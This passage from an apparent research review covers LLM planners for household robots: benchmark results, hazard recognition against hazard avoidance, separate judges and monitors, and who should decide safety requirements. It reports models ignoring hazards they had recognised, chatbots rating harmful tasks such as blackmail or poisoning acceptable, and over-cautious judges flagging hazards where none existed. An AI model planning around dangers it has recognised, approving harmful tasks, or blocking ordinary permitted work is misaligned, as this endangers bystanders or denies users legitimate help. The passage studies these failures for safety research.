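As judges, the models classified 1,000 single actions, half of them safe and half unsafe. Whether an action was safe could depend on the scene. Wiping a stove burner with a cloth is fine when the burner is cold but a fire risk when it is hot. As planners, the models wrote complete plans for 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato or making coffee. The scenes for these tasks averaged 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, and every task had at least one safe solution. To microwave a slice of potato, for example, a robot might have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid an expired potato, wash a plate and close the fridge afterwards.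 A simulator checked for hazards before each action and again at the end.

| Model | Single actions judged correctly | Tasks completed safely, no mention of safety | Tasks completed safely, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.60% | 15.64% | 31.28% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.70% | 25.10% | 53.09% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.20% | 35.80% | 78.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.50% | 25.93% | 63.79% |

Of these four models, Qwen3-32B was the best at judging single actions but by far the worst at planning. Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to avoid them over a long plan.

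Part of this gap is simple arithmetic. Qwen recognised 91.8% of the unsafe actions. If it met all 12 hazards in an average task, avoided every one that it recognised and made independent errors, it would get through without a hazard in

0.918¹² ≈ 36%

of tasks. With its best method, it actually avoided all hazards in 50.62% of tasks, presumably because many plans never reached some of the hazards. It also completed only 53.09% of the tasks, safely or not. So its score of 31.28% says more about weak planning and the number of hazards than about ignoring dangers it had recognised.

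This argument doesn't work for Gemini. It recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, so the same calculation predicts that it would avoid all 12 hazards about 91% of the time. But it did so 37.45% of the time when the prompt didn't mention safety. Gemini completed 93.42% of the tasks in that condition, so weak planning doesn't explain the gap either.

### Telling the planner to be safe

The two halves of the test used different instructions. As a judge, each model received a list of the kinds of hazard to consider. As a planner, it at first received only the task, the scene, the available actions and two examples of successful plans from hazard-free homes. A person told to boil a potato would also notice fewer hazards than someone doing a safety inspection.

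Farag and colleagues then added help in stages. They replaced the examples with plans that dealt with hazards, added written safety guidelines, and finally asked the model to review its own plan and revise it. Gemini improved with each combination:

| Help given to Gemini-3-pro | Completed the task | Avoided all hazards | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.42% | 37.45% | 35.80% |
| Examples of safe plans | 93.83% | 59.67% | 58.02% |
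| Guidelines | 93.00% | 70.37% | 67.49% |
| Examples and guidelines | 93.83% | 79.42% | 76.13% |
| Examples, guidelines and self-review | 90.12% | 84.77% | 78.19% |

Much of the apparent failure to act on knowledge was therefore a failure to apply it without a reminder. Adding a few lines of guidelines nearly doubled Gemini's score and took far fewer resources than using a separate judge. *SAPO*, another benchmark of household planning, similarly found that language models' performance dropped sharply on tasks with implicit safety constraints.

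The improvement would probably be smaller in a real home. GPT-5 wrote the guidelines by summarising the hazards in the test, so they roughly described what the planner would face. The guidelines helped the smaller open models only slightly. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 15.64% to 16.87% with guidelines alone, but reached 30.86% with examples of safe plans.

Even with all this help, Gemini failed to complete more than a fifth of the tasks safely. Not all of these failures were serious. Most involved a hazard left behind at the end of the task, and the test counts an open fridge as well as a burning stove. GPT-5-mini and Claude still triggered about 15% of the hazards in the second-highest severity category, which includes running a microwave with a sponge inside.

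Self-review raised the share of tasks Gemini completed safely by only about two percentage points, and it made GPT-5-mini worse overall. The share of GPT-5-mini's plans without hazards rose from 60.91% to 69.96%, but the model completed so many fewer tasks that its combined score fell from 53.09% to 48.15%.

### Recognising a hazard and leaving it there

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) placed six kinds of hazard in simulated kitchens, including metal in a microwave, a phone in a sink and a stove left on. It tested 11 models that accept images, each as both a judge and a planner. As a judge, the model had to determine whether the scene contained a hazard and identify it. As a planner, it had to choose the robot's next action, with instructions to deal with all hazards before continuing the task.

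In one scene, a model acting as judge correctly reported a phone in the sink, but as planner it wrote that there were no hazards and turned on the tap. The researchers examined 162 responses by hand. The most common error, with 55 cases, was that the model identified a hazard as judge but ignored it when planning. In scenes with metal or another unsuitable object in the microwave, more than half of the planners' wrong actions were to close the microwave or switch it on.

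The published averages are enough to estimate how often a model corrects a hazard that it recognises. Let R be the share of hazards recognised, C the share corrected, and A the share on which the two results agree, meaning that the model either recognised and corrected the hazard or did neither. The share both recognised and corrected is then

(R + C + A − 1) / 2.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro is given a written description of the scene as well as the image, R is 0.925, C is 0.601 and A is 0.652. The formula gives 0.589, which is 64% of the hazards the model recognised. The table gives the same calculation for three other models, and how often each one reported a hazard in scenes where the researchers had placed none.

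| Model | Recognised | Corrected | Corrected, out of those recognised | Hazard reported where none was placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% | 64% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 ER | 77.9% | 45.7% | 55% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% | 19% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% | 28% | 57.0% |

None of these models reliably avoided the dangers they recognised, even after the researchers told them to. This is the most direct answer available to the section's question.

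The scoring was strict, however. The planner had to choose the one correct action immediately and label it as removing a hazard. A planner that meant to put down a cup before closing the cabinet would have failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 76.5% of the open cabinets but closed only 11.8% of them. Because of the cost, the researchers tested this model on only 100 examples, so the figures for each hazard are rough.

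The task also requires more than avoiding harm. The planner often had to fix an existing hazard, such as a stove that someone else had left on. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules would let a robot leave the stove on. A model that fails to turn the stove off might still refuse to put a towel on it.

### Advice from a separate judge

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suspected that the planning task drew the model's attention away from hazards, so they ran a second copy of each open model as a judge and gave its answer to the planner. The share of hazards that Qwen 3 VL 32B corrected rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. For unsuitable objects in the microwave, it rose from 0.7% to 71.1%. Since the judge and planner were the same model, the planner could presumably already recognise these hazards.

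The judge's advice didn't always help. Qwen's judge recognised almost every stove left on, yet the planner corrected only 43.7% of them with the advice, compared with 71.2% without it. The judge recognised 57.2% of all hazards, and the planner acted on at most 57% of those correct warnings.

If a judge only advises, the planner can ignore the advice, so part of the original problem remains. A judge that can reject the plan, as in RuleGraph, doesn't depend on the planner following advice, and neither does an exact rule. For example, the simulator in CAPSafe caught every hazard covered by its 41 written definitions, including those Gemini had missed when reviewing its own plan.

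### The cost of over-caution

A check that can stop the robot also has to let it work, and some of the best detectors of danger are poor at recognising safety. In CAPSafe, Gemini-3-pro judged 22.7% of safe actions to be unsafe. Suppose a plan has 20 safe actions and Gemini judges each one separately with this error rate. The chance that it approves them all is

0.773²⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in practice, because the safe actions in the test resembled dangerous ones, and few homes contain so many actions like that. Qwen3-32B misjudged only 6.6% of the same safe actions while recognising 91.8% of the unsafe ones, so a model can recognise most dangers without raising so many false alarms.

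Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in SafetyALFRED are more worrying. It recognised 92.5% of the real hazards but also reported hazards in 87.1% of the scenes without one. It wasn't just answering yes every time, because it had to name the right hazard to get credit. Some of its warnings in the scenes without a hazard may also have been reasonable, since ordinary kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces. But if this model could veto plans, the robot would rarely finish a recipe. As a planner, the model failed to act on some of the hazards it had reported as a judge, which may even have been useful because many of those hazards weren't there.

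This drawback got less attention in earlier tests. SafeAgentBench, which Yin and colleagues published in 2024, has 750 tasks and tests, among other things, whether a robot refuses dangerous instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best system in that paper refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. But even a high refusal rate on dangerous requests wouldn't show whether a robot was careful or refused everything. In DESPITE and CAPSafe, every task has a safe solution, so a robot that does nothing fails.

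A planner can fail to deal with a hazard, fail to finish its task, or both. Over whole tasks in SafetyALFRED, Gemini 2.5 Pro with scene descriptions dealt with the hazards and finished the task in 27% of cases. In 36% it dealt with the hazards but failed the task, in 16% it finished the task but left a hazard, and in 21% it did neither.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The results don't show whether the gap is closing. In DESPITE, Gemini 3 Pro planned slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a slightly smaller share of its valid plans was safe (71.5% compared with 73.4%), a difference small enough to be chance.

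To settle the question, researchers would need to measure recognition and avoidance on the same dangers, under the same instructions, with current models. Each scene should have a harmless twin, such as a kitchen with the same knife and table but no child. In separate sessions, the model would list the dangers in the scene and write a plan. Several people, including some who live in homes like these, would decide which plans were dangerous. The main result would be

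the number of dangers recognised and avoided ÷ the number of dangers recognised,

alongside the share of harmless twins for which the robot completed its task.

The researchers would repeat the test with five versions of the planner: one with no safety instructions, one told to be safe, one that reviews its own plan, one that receives a judge's advice and one whose judge can reject the plan. Each version should get the same amount of computation, because a second opinion would otherwise add more. The test should use dangers that the instructions and examples don't describe.

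If the ratio came close to 100% once the planner was told to be safe, a better planner would be enough for any danger the model can recognise. A judge built on the same model would add little, because it would tend to miss the same dangers. If the ratio instead stayed near the 64% estimated for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only a judge that could reject plans raised it without blocking harmless ones, the robot would need a separate check however well it planned.

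## Can the requirements be settled before the plan is judged, and by whom?

A separate check needs requirements to test the plan against. People who favour written rules think designers can list the important ones in advance. People who favour learned judgement, or asking the user, reply that there are always more to add. Both sides also have to say whose requirements count, because the person giving the order, the people nearby and the robot's owner may want different things, and the law may require something else.

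The evidence supports the rule-writers on serious physical harm, at least where a robot has a known job in a known place. It supports their critics on manners, privacy and the use of ordinary objects, where small details of the setting can change the answer and people often disagree.

### What safety standards list

Safety standards are the best example for those who would write the rules in advance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and another for service robots, ISO 13482. The current edition of ISO 10218 came out in 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report. ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and *Robotics* (2025), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists the final draft of a second edition.

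ISO 10218 divides the work of finding hazards. Part 1 covers the robot itself and mainly concerns its manufacturer. Part 2 concerns the integrator, who builds the robot into a complete application such as a welding cell. A factory that assembles its own cell from purchased equipment takes on the integrator's duties, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out. In the scope of Part 1, ISO (2025) notes that applications such as welding, laser cutting and machining can create additional hazards, which the application's designers have to address. The standard therefore sets requirements for known hazards and leaves others to someone who knows the workplace.

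Part 1 also covers specified kinds of misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and ISO uses the same wording for the integrator in Part 2.

Neither the café robot nor the kitchen robot falls under ISO 10218, which excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute, says that designers can still apply the standard's principles to other robots. ISO 13482 is a closer fit. According to its abstract, the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots, physical contact with people, and functional safety, meaning that the robot's protective functions work when someone needs them. The abstract doesn't mention social norms. A requirement about contact could apply to the attack on the queue, but not to the threat, in which the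 robot touches nobody.

Dangerous uses of ordinary objects are harder to list. A welding robot has one tool and a fixed place to use it, while a household robot can pick up whatever is in the kitchen. A kitchen with 100 objects has 4,950 pairs, and many dangers come from pairs, such as a fork in a microwave or a towel on a stove. General rules shorten the list, since a ban on metal in the microwave covers every fork and spoon. But somebody has to think of each rule, and adding one that was missed could take eight years, until the next edition.

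### Norms that depend on the setting

*NormBank*, a structured collection of about 155,000 social norms, suggests that designers can list the kinds of facts that matter, but not every case. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built it by giving people a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asking when others would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting is unexpected from the dentist, for instance, and from a patient who is still checking in.

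Small changes in the situation can make an acceptable action unacceptable. A customer may drink coffee in a café, but a barista who is serving may not. Conditions can also interact. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. Rules that approved the first two cases separately would wrongly permit the third. Ziems and colleagues call it intractable to enumerate all the possible conditions.

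Their results are also somewhat encouraging for rule-writers. About 94% of the conditions people used fitted categories the researchers had prepared, such as a person's role or the time of day, and for 69% the exact value was already on a menu. The menus worked worst for describing what else a person was doing at the time, and people had to write their own answer in 59% of those cases. A designer could therefore require a robot to find out who is present and what they are doing before it acts, even without a rule for each combination.

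### How far people agree

Independent evaluators voted on a sample of the norms in NormBank, and the majority marked only 55% as fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview. For example, one person knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, while another marked this as unexpected.

This probably exaggerates disagreement about everyday situations, because the researchers encouraged people to think of unusual ones. Evaluators marked 61% of the norms from one version of GPT-3 as correct, and the researchers found that its answers tended to be more conventional. "Unexpected" can also mean merely uncommon, so the labels aren't a direct measure of what people would accept.

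Agreement looks much higher in *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,853 multiple-choice questions made from first-person videos in which norms conflict. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping conflicts with staying safe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first. People chose both the best action and the best reason for it 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

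But the researchers removed many of the harder questions before measuring this. They revised or rejected any question on which two people disagreed about the best action, which halved the number of usable questions. The 92.4% therefore measures how often people agree on questions that others had already agreed on. When Rezaei and colleagues wrote 11 new questions about footage from a robot assistant, people got 8 right, though 11 questions are too few to show much.

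People's mistakes were also more often about priorities than the models' were. They recognised the relevant norms but put a different one first. This is a problem for a list of requirements, because people can approve every item and still disagree about a plan that has to break one. DESPITE's reviewers had the same kind of difficulty with dangers a model had proposed, and they rejected more than half of the tasks drawn from social norms.

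Everyone who wrote or checked norms for NormBank and EgoNormia lived in the United States. A robot sold worldwide would meet more disagreement than either project measured.

### Different homes

Preferences also vary between people who share a culture. Most people in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's survey would tolerate a cleaning robot that wet the wall, but some would not, so neither a ban nor a general permission would suit everyone. Other differences can matter much more. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, mention that some blind people organise their belongings carefully so that they can find them. A robot that moved these to more usual places could make the home much harder for them to use.

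A robot could try to guess such preferences from what it knows about a person, but this can easily become discrimination. Azeem and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, unfinished sentences about a robot's work and measured the probability of each possible ending. In one test, an office-cleaning robot had to predict from a description of a room's occupant whether the room would be clean, acceptable or dirty. GPT-3.5 usually gave "dirty" a probability of about zero, but gave it at least 80% if the occupant was a teenager, had ADHD or was "Gypsy". It did not do this for "Romani", a word for the same people. When the robot needed help to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 gave asking a nondisabled person a higher probability than asking a disabled person in all but one of the comparisons shown, which covered various disabilities.

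Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better on these sentences. But even an accurate average for a group doesn't show what a particular person wants. The robot would do better to ask that person, within the limits on people's patience described earlier, or to learn from how their household lives.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Asking people which plan they prefer assumes that they prefer the plans that serve them best. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, language models wrote two plans for a person, rather than a robot, to follow. Users chose the plan they thought would help more. They then followed one of the two, assigned at random, using a calculator or a web search.

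The researchers measured how accurately and quickly people solved each question with each plan, and adjusted the results for differences in skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Personal taste doesn't explain these low rates, because people did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

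People seem to have judged the plans largely by how they looked. They tended to prefer short plans, and for one maths question everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant last step. Other faults appeared only when somebody followed the plan. One trivia plan looked efficient because it needed only one web search, but the search led to the wrong page.

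The study is better evidence that people are poor at foreseeing how a plan will go than that they don't know what they want from a robot. Its questions had correct answers, so people could be wrong about whether a plan would help them find those answers. A parent who doesn't want a knife on the table isn't making a prediction that could turn out wrong in the same way. But the parent might approve of putting the knife in the drawer because it sounds tidy, then discover that the child can open it. This is why the definition of a wanted plan requires that people understand what the plan does.

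Replacing preferences with a measure of benefit can be paternalistic, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that brings decaffeinated coffee because its user sleeps badly may be right about the sleep, but it has still brought a drink the user didn't want.

### Users who want the harmful plan

A user can also fully understand a harmful plan and want it. In a second experiment, Azeem and colleagues wrote 31 harmful tasks for a robot, including theft, blackmail, poisoning and sexual predation. They gave these tasks, along with some ordinary household and office tasks, to four chatbots available in December 2023. Each chatbot rated how difficult the tasks were for a robot, once when also asked whether they were acceptable and once without that question.

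| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable, out of 31 | Harmful tasks rated feasible, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, with GPT-4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 | 8 | 17 |
| HuggingChat, with Llama 2 | 10 | 13 |

The feasibility ratings come from the run that did not ask about acceptability. Azeem and colleagues count both kinds of rating as safety failures and consider a system unsafe after a single failure, as an engineer would with a critical aircraft part. The acceptability ratings are the stronger evidence, because a chatbot that rates theft as feasible may just be answering accurately about what a robot arm can do.

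The exact numbers mean little today because the models are almost three years old, each ran only once under each condition, and they rated tasks without writing plans or controlling a robot. But their mistakes show why a list of forbidden words is not enough. All four models rejected a task that used the words "sexual predation", yet two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Whoever writes the requirements has to make them apply to what the robot would do, however the user describes the task.

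Taking away people's mobility aids without permission was the only harmful task that all four chatbots let through. The same movements are acceptable if a wheelchair user asks the robot to put the chair in the corner. A rule about wheelchairs and corners can't distinguish the two cases unless it also covers who gave permission. Checking that the robot does what the person giving the orders wants can't distinguish them either, because it does so in both cases.

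### Who should decide what

The user is therefore only one of the people with a claim. Bystanders have a claim over their own bodies, belongings and places in the queue, and they never agreed to take part in the user's errand. The owner of a café or a robot can set rules for it, but owning a robot doesn't give someone authority over everyone it meets. Azeem and colleagues point to domestic abuse, where the abuser could use a robot to watch or hurt someone in the same home. The law limits users, bystanders and owners, but it differs between countries and leaves most questions of manners open.

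For the running examples, authority could reasonably be divided like this:

| Question | Who should normally decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| May the robot injure or threaten a customer? | the law | neither the user nor the café's owner can permit it |
| May the robot go ahead of a customer? | that customer | the customer can't give away other people's places |
| May the robot pick up the café's knife? | the café's owner | only for a harmless purpose |
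| Where does the knife go at home? | the parent | out of the child's reach |
| Which coffee should the robot buy? | the user | what the user can afford |

Under this division, a customer can choose to let the robot through, which the earlier rule about keeping customers ahead until they are served would have forbidden. The child is a harder case because children are among the bystanders most at risk, but a two-year-old can't judge a plan involving a knife. Someone else has to decide, usually the parent, who may also be the user in a hurry.

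### Fixed limits with preferences inside them

An obvious compromise is to fix a small number of prohibitions in advance and let personal preferences decide everything else. The robot would choose

the plan the user likes best, among the valid plans that break no prohibition.

The strictest rules are applied first, as in Weld and Etzioni's planner, so the 5-action attack is ruled out however much a user values a quick coffee. Within those rules, the parent can have the knife kept in the drawer and the cook can have it left on the chopping board, without anyone writing a universal rule about knives.

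This is probably the best arrangement available, but it doesn't remove the disagreement about lists, because some of the fixed prohibitions still need interpretation. In one of the harmful tasks, the robot takes a photograph to somebody and says everything will be safe if they put $200 in its hand. In an office this looks like blackmail, but Azeem and colleagues point out that at an art gallery it could be an ordinary sale. People can easily agree in advance to prohibit blackmail, but recognising it requires facts about the setting, so a judge model or a person may have to apply even a rule that everyone accepts.

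People may also want different things within the limits. Suppose the cook would gain 3 points from having the knife at hand and a nervous guest would gain 2 from having it put away. Adding the scores favours the cook, but a second nervous guest would reverse the result, and anyone could win by exaggerating. Giving one person priority avoids adding scores, but the household then has to agree on who that is. The robot may also be unable to ask everyone before it starts, since the guest might arrive halfway through the plan.

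Finally, the prohibitions may exclude every useful plan. Azeem and colleagues treat refusing an acceptable task as safe, which is reasonable when the task is washing dishes but not when it is fetching an asthma inhaler. A robot with strict prohibitions therefore needs a fallback when it refuses, such as calling a person who can help.

### Testing whether the list ends

Researchers could measure how long the list has to be. Several teams would write prohibitions for household robots and put them in order of importance, without seeing the homes in the test. The researchers would then collect plans from robots in many different homes and have the user, another resident and a visitor judge each plan separately. They would ask for verdicts before and after showing a simulation of the result, because people may not foresee what a plan will do. For the first n rules on a list, the main measure would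 be

the number of unacceptable plans that the n rules catch ÷ the number of unacceptable plans.

If the rules caught close to 100% of dangers after a few dozen had been written, and kept doing so in new homes, the rule-writers would be right that requirements can be settled in advance. If each new home produced dangers that the list missed, robots would need learned judgement or would have to ask more questions. Researchers should report serious injuries separately, since a list that missed only bad manners would still be very useful. They should also count how many plans people want that the rules block, because a rule against moving anything would catch almost every danger but block most useful plans too.

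The separate verdicts would show how much of the difficulty comes from differences between homes and how much from differences between the people in them. If residents of the same home usually agreed with each other but not with the family next door, a robot could learn each home's rules. If they disagreed about the same plan in the same kitchen, a longer list of requirements or a better judge would not produce a verdict they all accepted, and the household would have to decide whose verdict is final.

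## Can a danger be seen in the plan before it is carried out?

Even if a household agrees on who has the final say, that person will be judging a written plan. A check by a parent, a rule or a language model can use only the information in the plan and the scene description. If that information doesn't reveal the danger, even a perfect check will approve the plan.

Checking the plan beforehand works well when the danger lies in the choice of actions, such as stabbing the people in a queue, but badly when the danger comes from how the robot moves or from something it finds halfway through the task. A household robot will meet both kinds of danger, so it needs checks during the task as well as before it.

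### Before the task or during it

Checking a plan before the robot acts matters because some harm is permanent, and a monitor that stops the robot after it has injured a customer can't undo the injury. An early check also lets people compare options, as when a parent chooses between the table and the drawer. Halfway through the task, the only choice may be to continue or stop, and stopping isn't always safe if the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil.

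*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which discusses robots that can attempt almost any task, distinguishes physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of unsafe physical states, such as collisions. Semantic safety depends on what objects are and what people do with them. For example, a robot can create a choking hazard by handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old without breaking any limit on speed or force. The paper treats the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum and points out that harm tends to come later at the semantic end.

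If a robot leaves a knife on a table, a child may not find it until ten minutes after the robot has left. A monitor that checks only for collisions and excessive force would not detect this danger, so it is easier to see in the plan than in the robot's movements.

A plan check arguably comes too early, because a plan leaves out most of what the robot will physically do. The plan also relies on a description of the scene that may be wrong or become wrong before the robot finishes.

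### A good plan, badly executed

Sinha and colleagues describe three places where a robot's behaviour can depart from what people want:

- **In the reasoning.** The robot works out how to turn off a building's power when no maintenance is scheduled.
- **In the action.** The robot plans to pick up a bag of chips, does so, and crushes the chips.
- **Between the two.** The robot gives a sensible plan and then does something else, or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

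Checking a plan can catch bad reasoning that shows in the plan, but it can't catch a robot crushing a bag of chips as it picks it up, because picking up the bag is the right step. The check also doesn't cover what the robot does if it departs from the approved plan.

*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot arm picked up a screwdriver and handed it to a person. The step "hand over the screwdriver" is the same whether the person receives the handle or the tip. Which end they receive depends on numbers, such as the angle of the gripper, that the robot chooses when it works out the movement.

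In their system, a language model writes the steps and a short program that scores how well each movement suits the user. For step t, Qₜ is the estimated probability that the movement works, and Fₜ is the estimated probability that it satisfies the user. The robot looks for the movements with the highest value of

Q₁F₁ × Q₂F₂ × … × QₙFₙ.

Multiplying Q by F prevents a high chance of success from making up for a bad handover. Suppose one movement is certain to work but points the tip at the user, so Q is 1 and F is 0. For another movement, both are 0.5. If the robot added the values, the two movements would tie at 1. Multiplying gives 0 and 0.25, so the robot chooses the second.

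Of 18 participants, 94% preferred this robot to one that planned only for success. But the instruction had explicitly asked for the handle, so the language model did not have to infer that requirement.

A modeller could include the screwdriver's direction in the plan by writing two handover actions, one for each direction, and forbidding one of them. But height, speed and grip also matter, and ten such yes-or-no details would turn one action into 1,024. Force is even harder to include, since the robot may have to adjust it as it senses the object.

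### Missing, wrong and outdated facts

A check can also fail because the robot has wrong information about the room. Kim and colleagues give the example of a cabinet door that looks accessible but has jammed. That error makes a plan fail, but more serious errors make a dangerous plan look safe. In the kitchen, the child may be behind the counter where the camera can't see her, the vision system may label her as a doll, or she may walk in after the robot has recorded the scene.

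Classical planning treats any fact missing from the state description as false, so a validator treats a child nobody has seen as absent. It would therefore approve a plan that leaves a knife on the table, despite a rule against doing so near a child. This differs from a harm missing from the planning model, because here the model can represent the child's presence but records it as false.

One remedy is to require evidence that the child is absent. The robot could put the knife on the table only if it had looked around the table in the last few seconds and seen nobody. A validator can test this like any other precondition, and a planner would add a step for looking. But if the robot's vision system misses 1 child in 20, the check will start from a false fact 1 time in 20 when a child is there, however good its other rules are.

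### Hazards that appear halfway

Some facts are unavailable until the robot has started. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses household tasks of this kind to test language models that accept images. In one example, the robot has to put an apple on a plate that is in a closed cabinet, and it discovers that the plate is dirty only after opening the door. A plan written beforehand can't mention dirt that nobody has seen, but it could include a step to inspect the plate.

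The benchmark has 161 scenarios with 388 risks in simulated homes. GPT-4o generated general safety principles, and people narrowed them down to 30, such as turning off a burner after use. The researchers then added objects that created risks, such as a bottle of oil on a stove. The model being tested chose one action at a time and received new images after each one.

Every risk has a trigger, which is an action aᵢ, and a condition C that must hold either before or after it:

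precaution: C is true in sᵢ₋₁

follow-up: C is true in sⱼ for some j ≥ i.

The plate must be clean before the robot puts the apple on it, and the stove must be off at some point after the robot has turned it on. A plan that wiped the plate only after putting the apple on it would still pass a check on the final state, because the plate would end up clean. About 24% of the risks require a precaution, like cleaning the plate, and 76% require a follow-up, like turning off the stove.

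Lu and colleagues compared three prompts. The mildest was a general reminder to consider hazards, the second was an instruction to list the risks before planning, and the third included the exact safety conditions for the task. All three mentioned safety, so the results don't show how the models behave when the prompt leaves it out.

| Model | Safety prompt | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Precautions taken | Follow-ups done |
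|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | list the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | exact conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | list the risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | exact conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% | 89.0% |
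| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general reminder | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | list the risks first | 56.3% | 33.8% | 51.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | exact conditions | 83.8% | 66.3% | 91.2% | 86.2% |

With only the general reminder, the models usually turned things off afterwards but took fewer than a third of the precautions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out many follow-up steps from its own list of past actions, while precautions depend more on looking at the scene. Listing the risks first more than doubled the precautions taken, but GPT-4o and Claude then completed far fewer tasks, so neither completed more tasks safely.

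Giving the models the exact conditions helped most. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing the hazard. That conclusion fits this result better than it fits SafetyALFRED, where planners often left hazards in place that they had recognised when acting as judges. But giving a model the exact conditions comes close to giving it the answer. A designer can know in advance that food belongs on a clean surface, but not that a particular plate is dirty.

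A difference of ten points between these three models could be chance, because their rates are consistent with a sample of about 80 tasks each. The scores for precautions and follow-ups count only the risks that a model triggered. When given the exact conditions, one small Qwen model scored 100% for precautions while completing less than 2% of the tasks. Nobody else moves in the simulation, so the test leaves out dangers such as a child walking into the kitchen.

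### Judging danger from images and video

If hazards can appear during the task, the robot has to recognise them through its cameras. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares recognising hazards visually with reading about them. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, succeeds the one Sermanet and colleagues used to test robot constitutions.

The written part of the test has 319 scenes based on hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored above 90%. They did worse at predicting how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%.

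The video test used generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds, some in which a safe scene turns dangerous and others that are confusing but put nobody at realistic risk. People labelled 287 of the clips. Claude's accuracy in recognising risks was 27% lower on the videos than on the written scenes, and GPT-5's was 40% lower. Gemini's dropped less. Differences between the scenes or oddities in the generated video may explain some of the drop. But a model watching a video also has to notice details, such as the pill, that are already stated in a written description. Judges that score well on written plans and scenes would probably do worse with video from a robot's own cameras.

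Jindal and colleagues also asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second of the human answer. In half a second, a robot arm moving at half a metre per second covers 25 centimetres, which could be the distance between a knife and a hand. The human answers were also inexact, since the researchers accepted videos for which those answers had a standard deviation of up to one second.

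The image part tested whether models could apply a robot's physical limits to objects in images. In one task, the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both, and the model has to point to the objects it can safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The test is hard because every image contained at least one unsuitable object and a single wrong point counted as a violation. Training a robotics model on just 200 examples, with reasoning that went through the objects one by one, gave it a lower violation rate than any of the major models.

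These results are from September 2025, so the gap between text and video may have narrowed since. Speed could still be a problem, because the smaller models that can react quickly generally scored lower than the large ones.

### Checks to add during the task

According to Kim and colleagues, a plan check can show that a system rejected a dangerous request, or that a plan satisfies explicit constraints or a formal specification, but these results "remain plan-level claims". RoboGuard's proof, for example, covers whether the plan satisfies the safety formula, but not whether the robot's arm will hit someone while carrying it out. Evidence from execution can show that a controller keeps every contact gentle, but not that the robot should be handing anyone a knife.

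The first thing to add is a check that the scene description is right, repeated just before any step that would be hard to undo. A separate program that locates objects looks more useful for this than asking the planner to describe the room again. When Lu and colleagues gave the models boxes marking the visible objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 65.7% of the hazards before planning, up from 47.8% without the boxes. Captions that the models wrote themselves didn't help, and most models did worse with them.

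The robot also needs monitoring while it acts. A typical monitor calculates a risk score rₜ at each moment and raises an alarm at

the first t for which rₜ ≥ ηₜ,

where ηₜ is a threshold that can change over time. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more needless stops. The alarm prevents harm only if the robot can respond before the harm occurs, so a heavy arm that takes a second to stop needs at least a second's warning.

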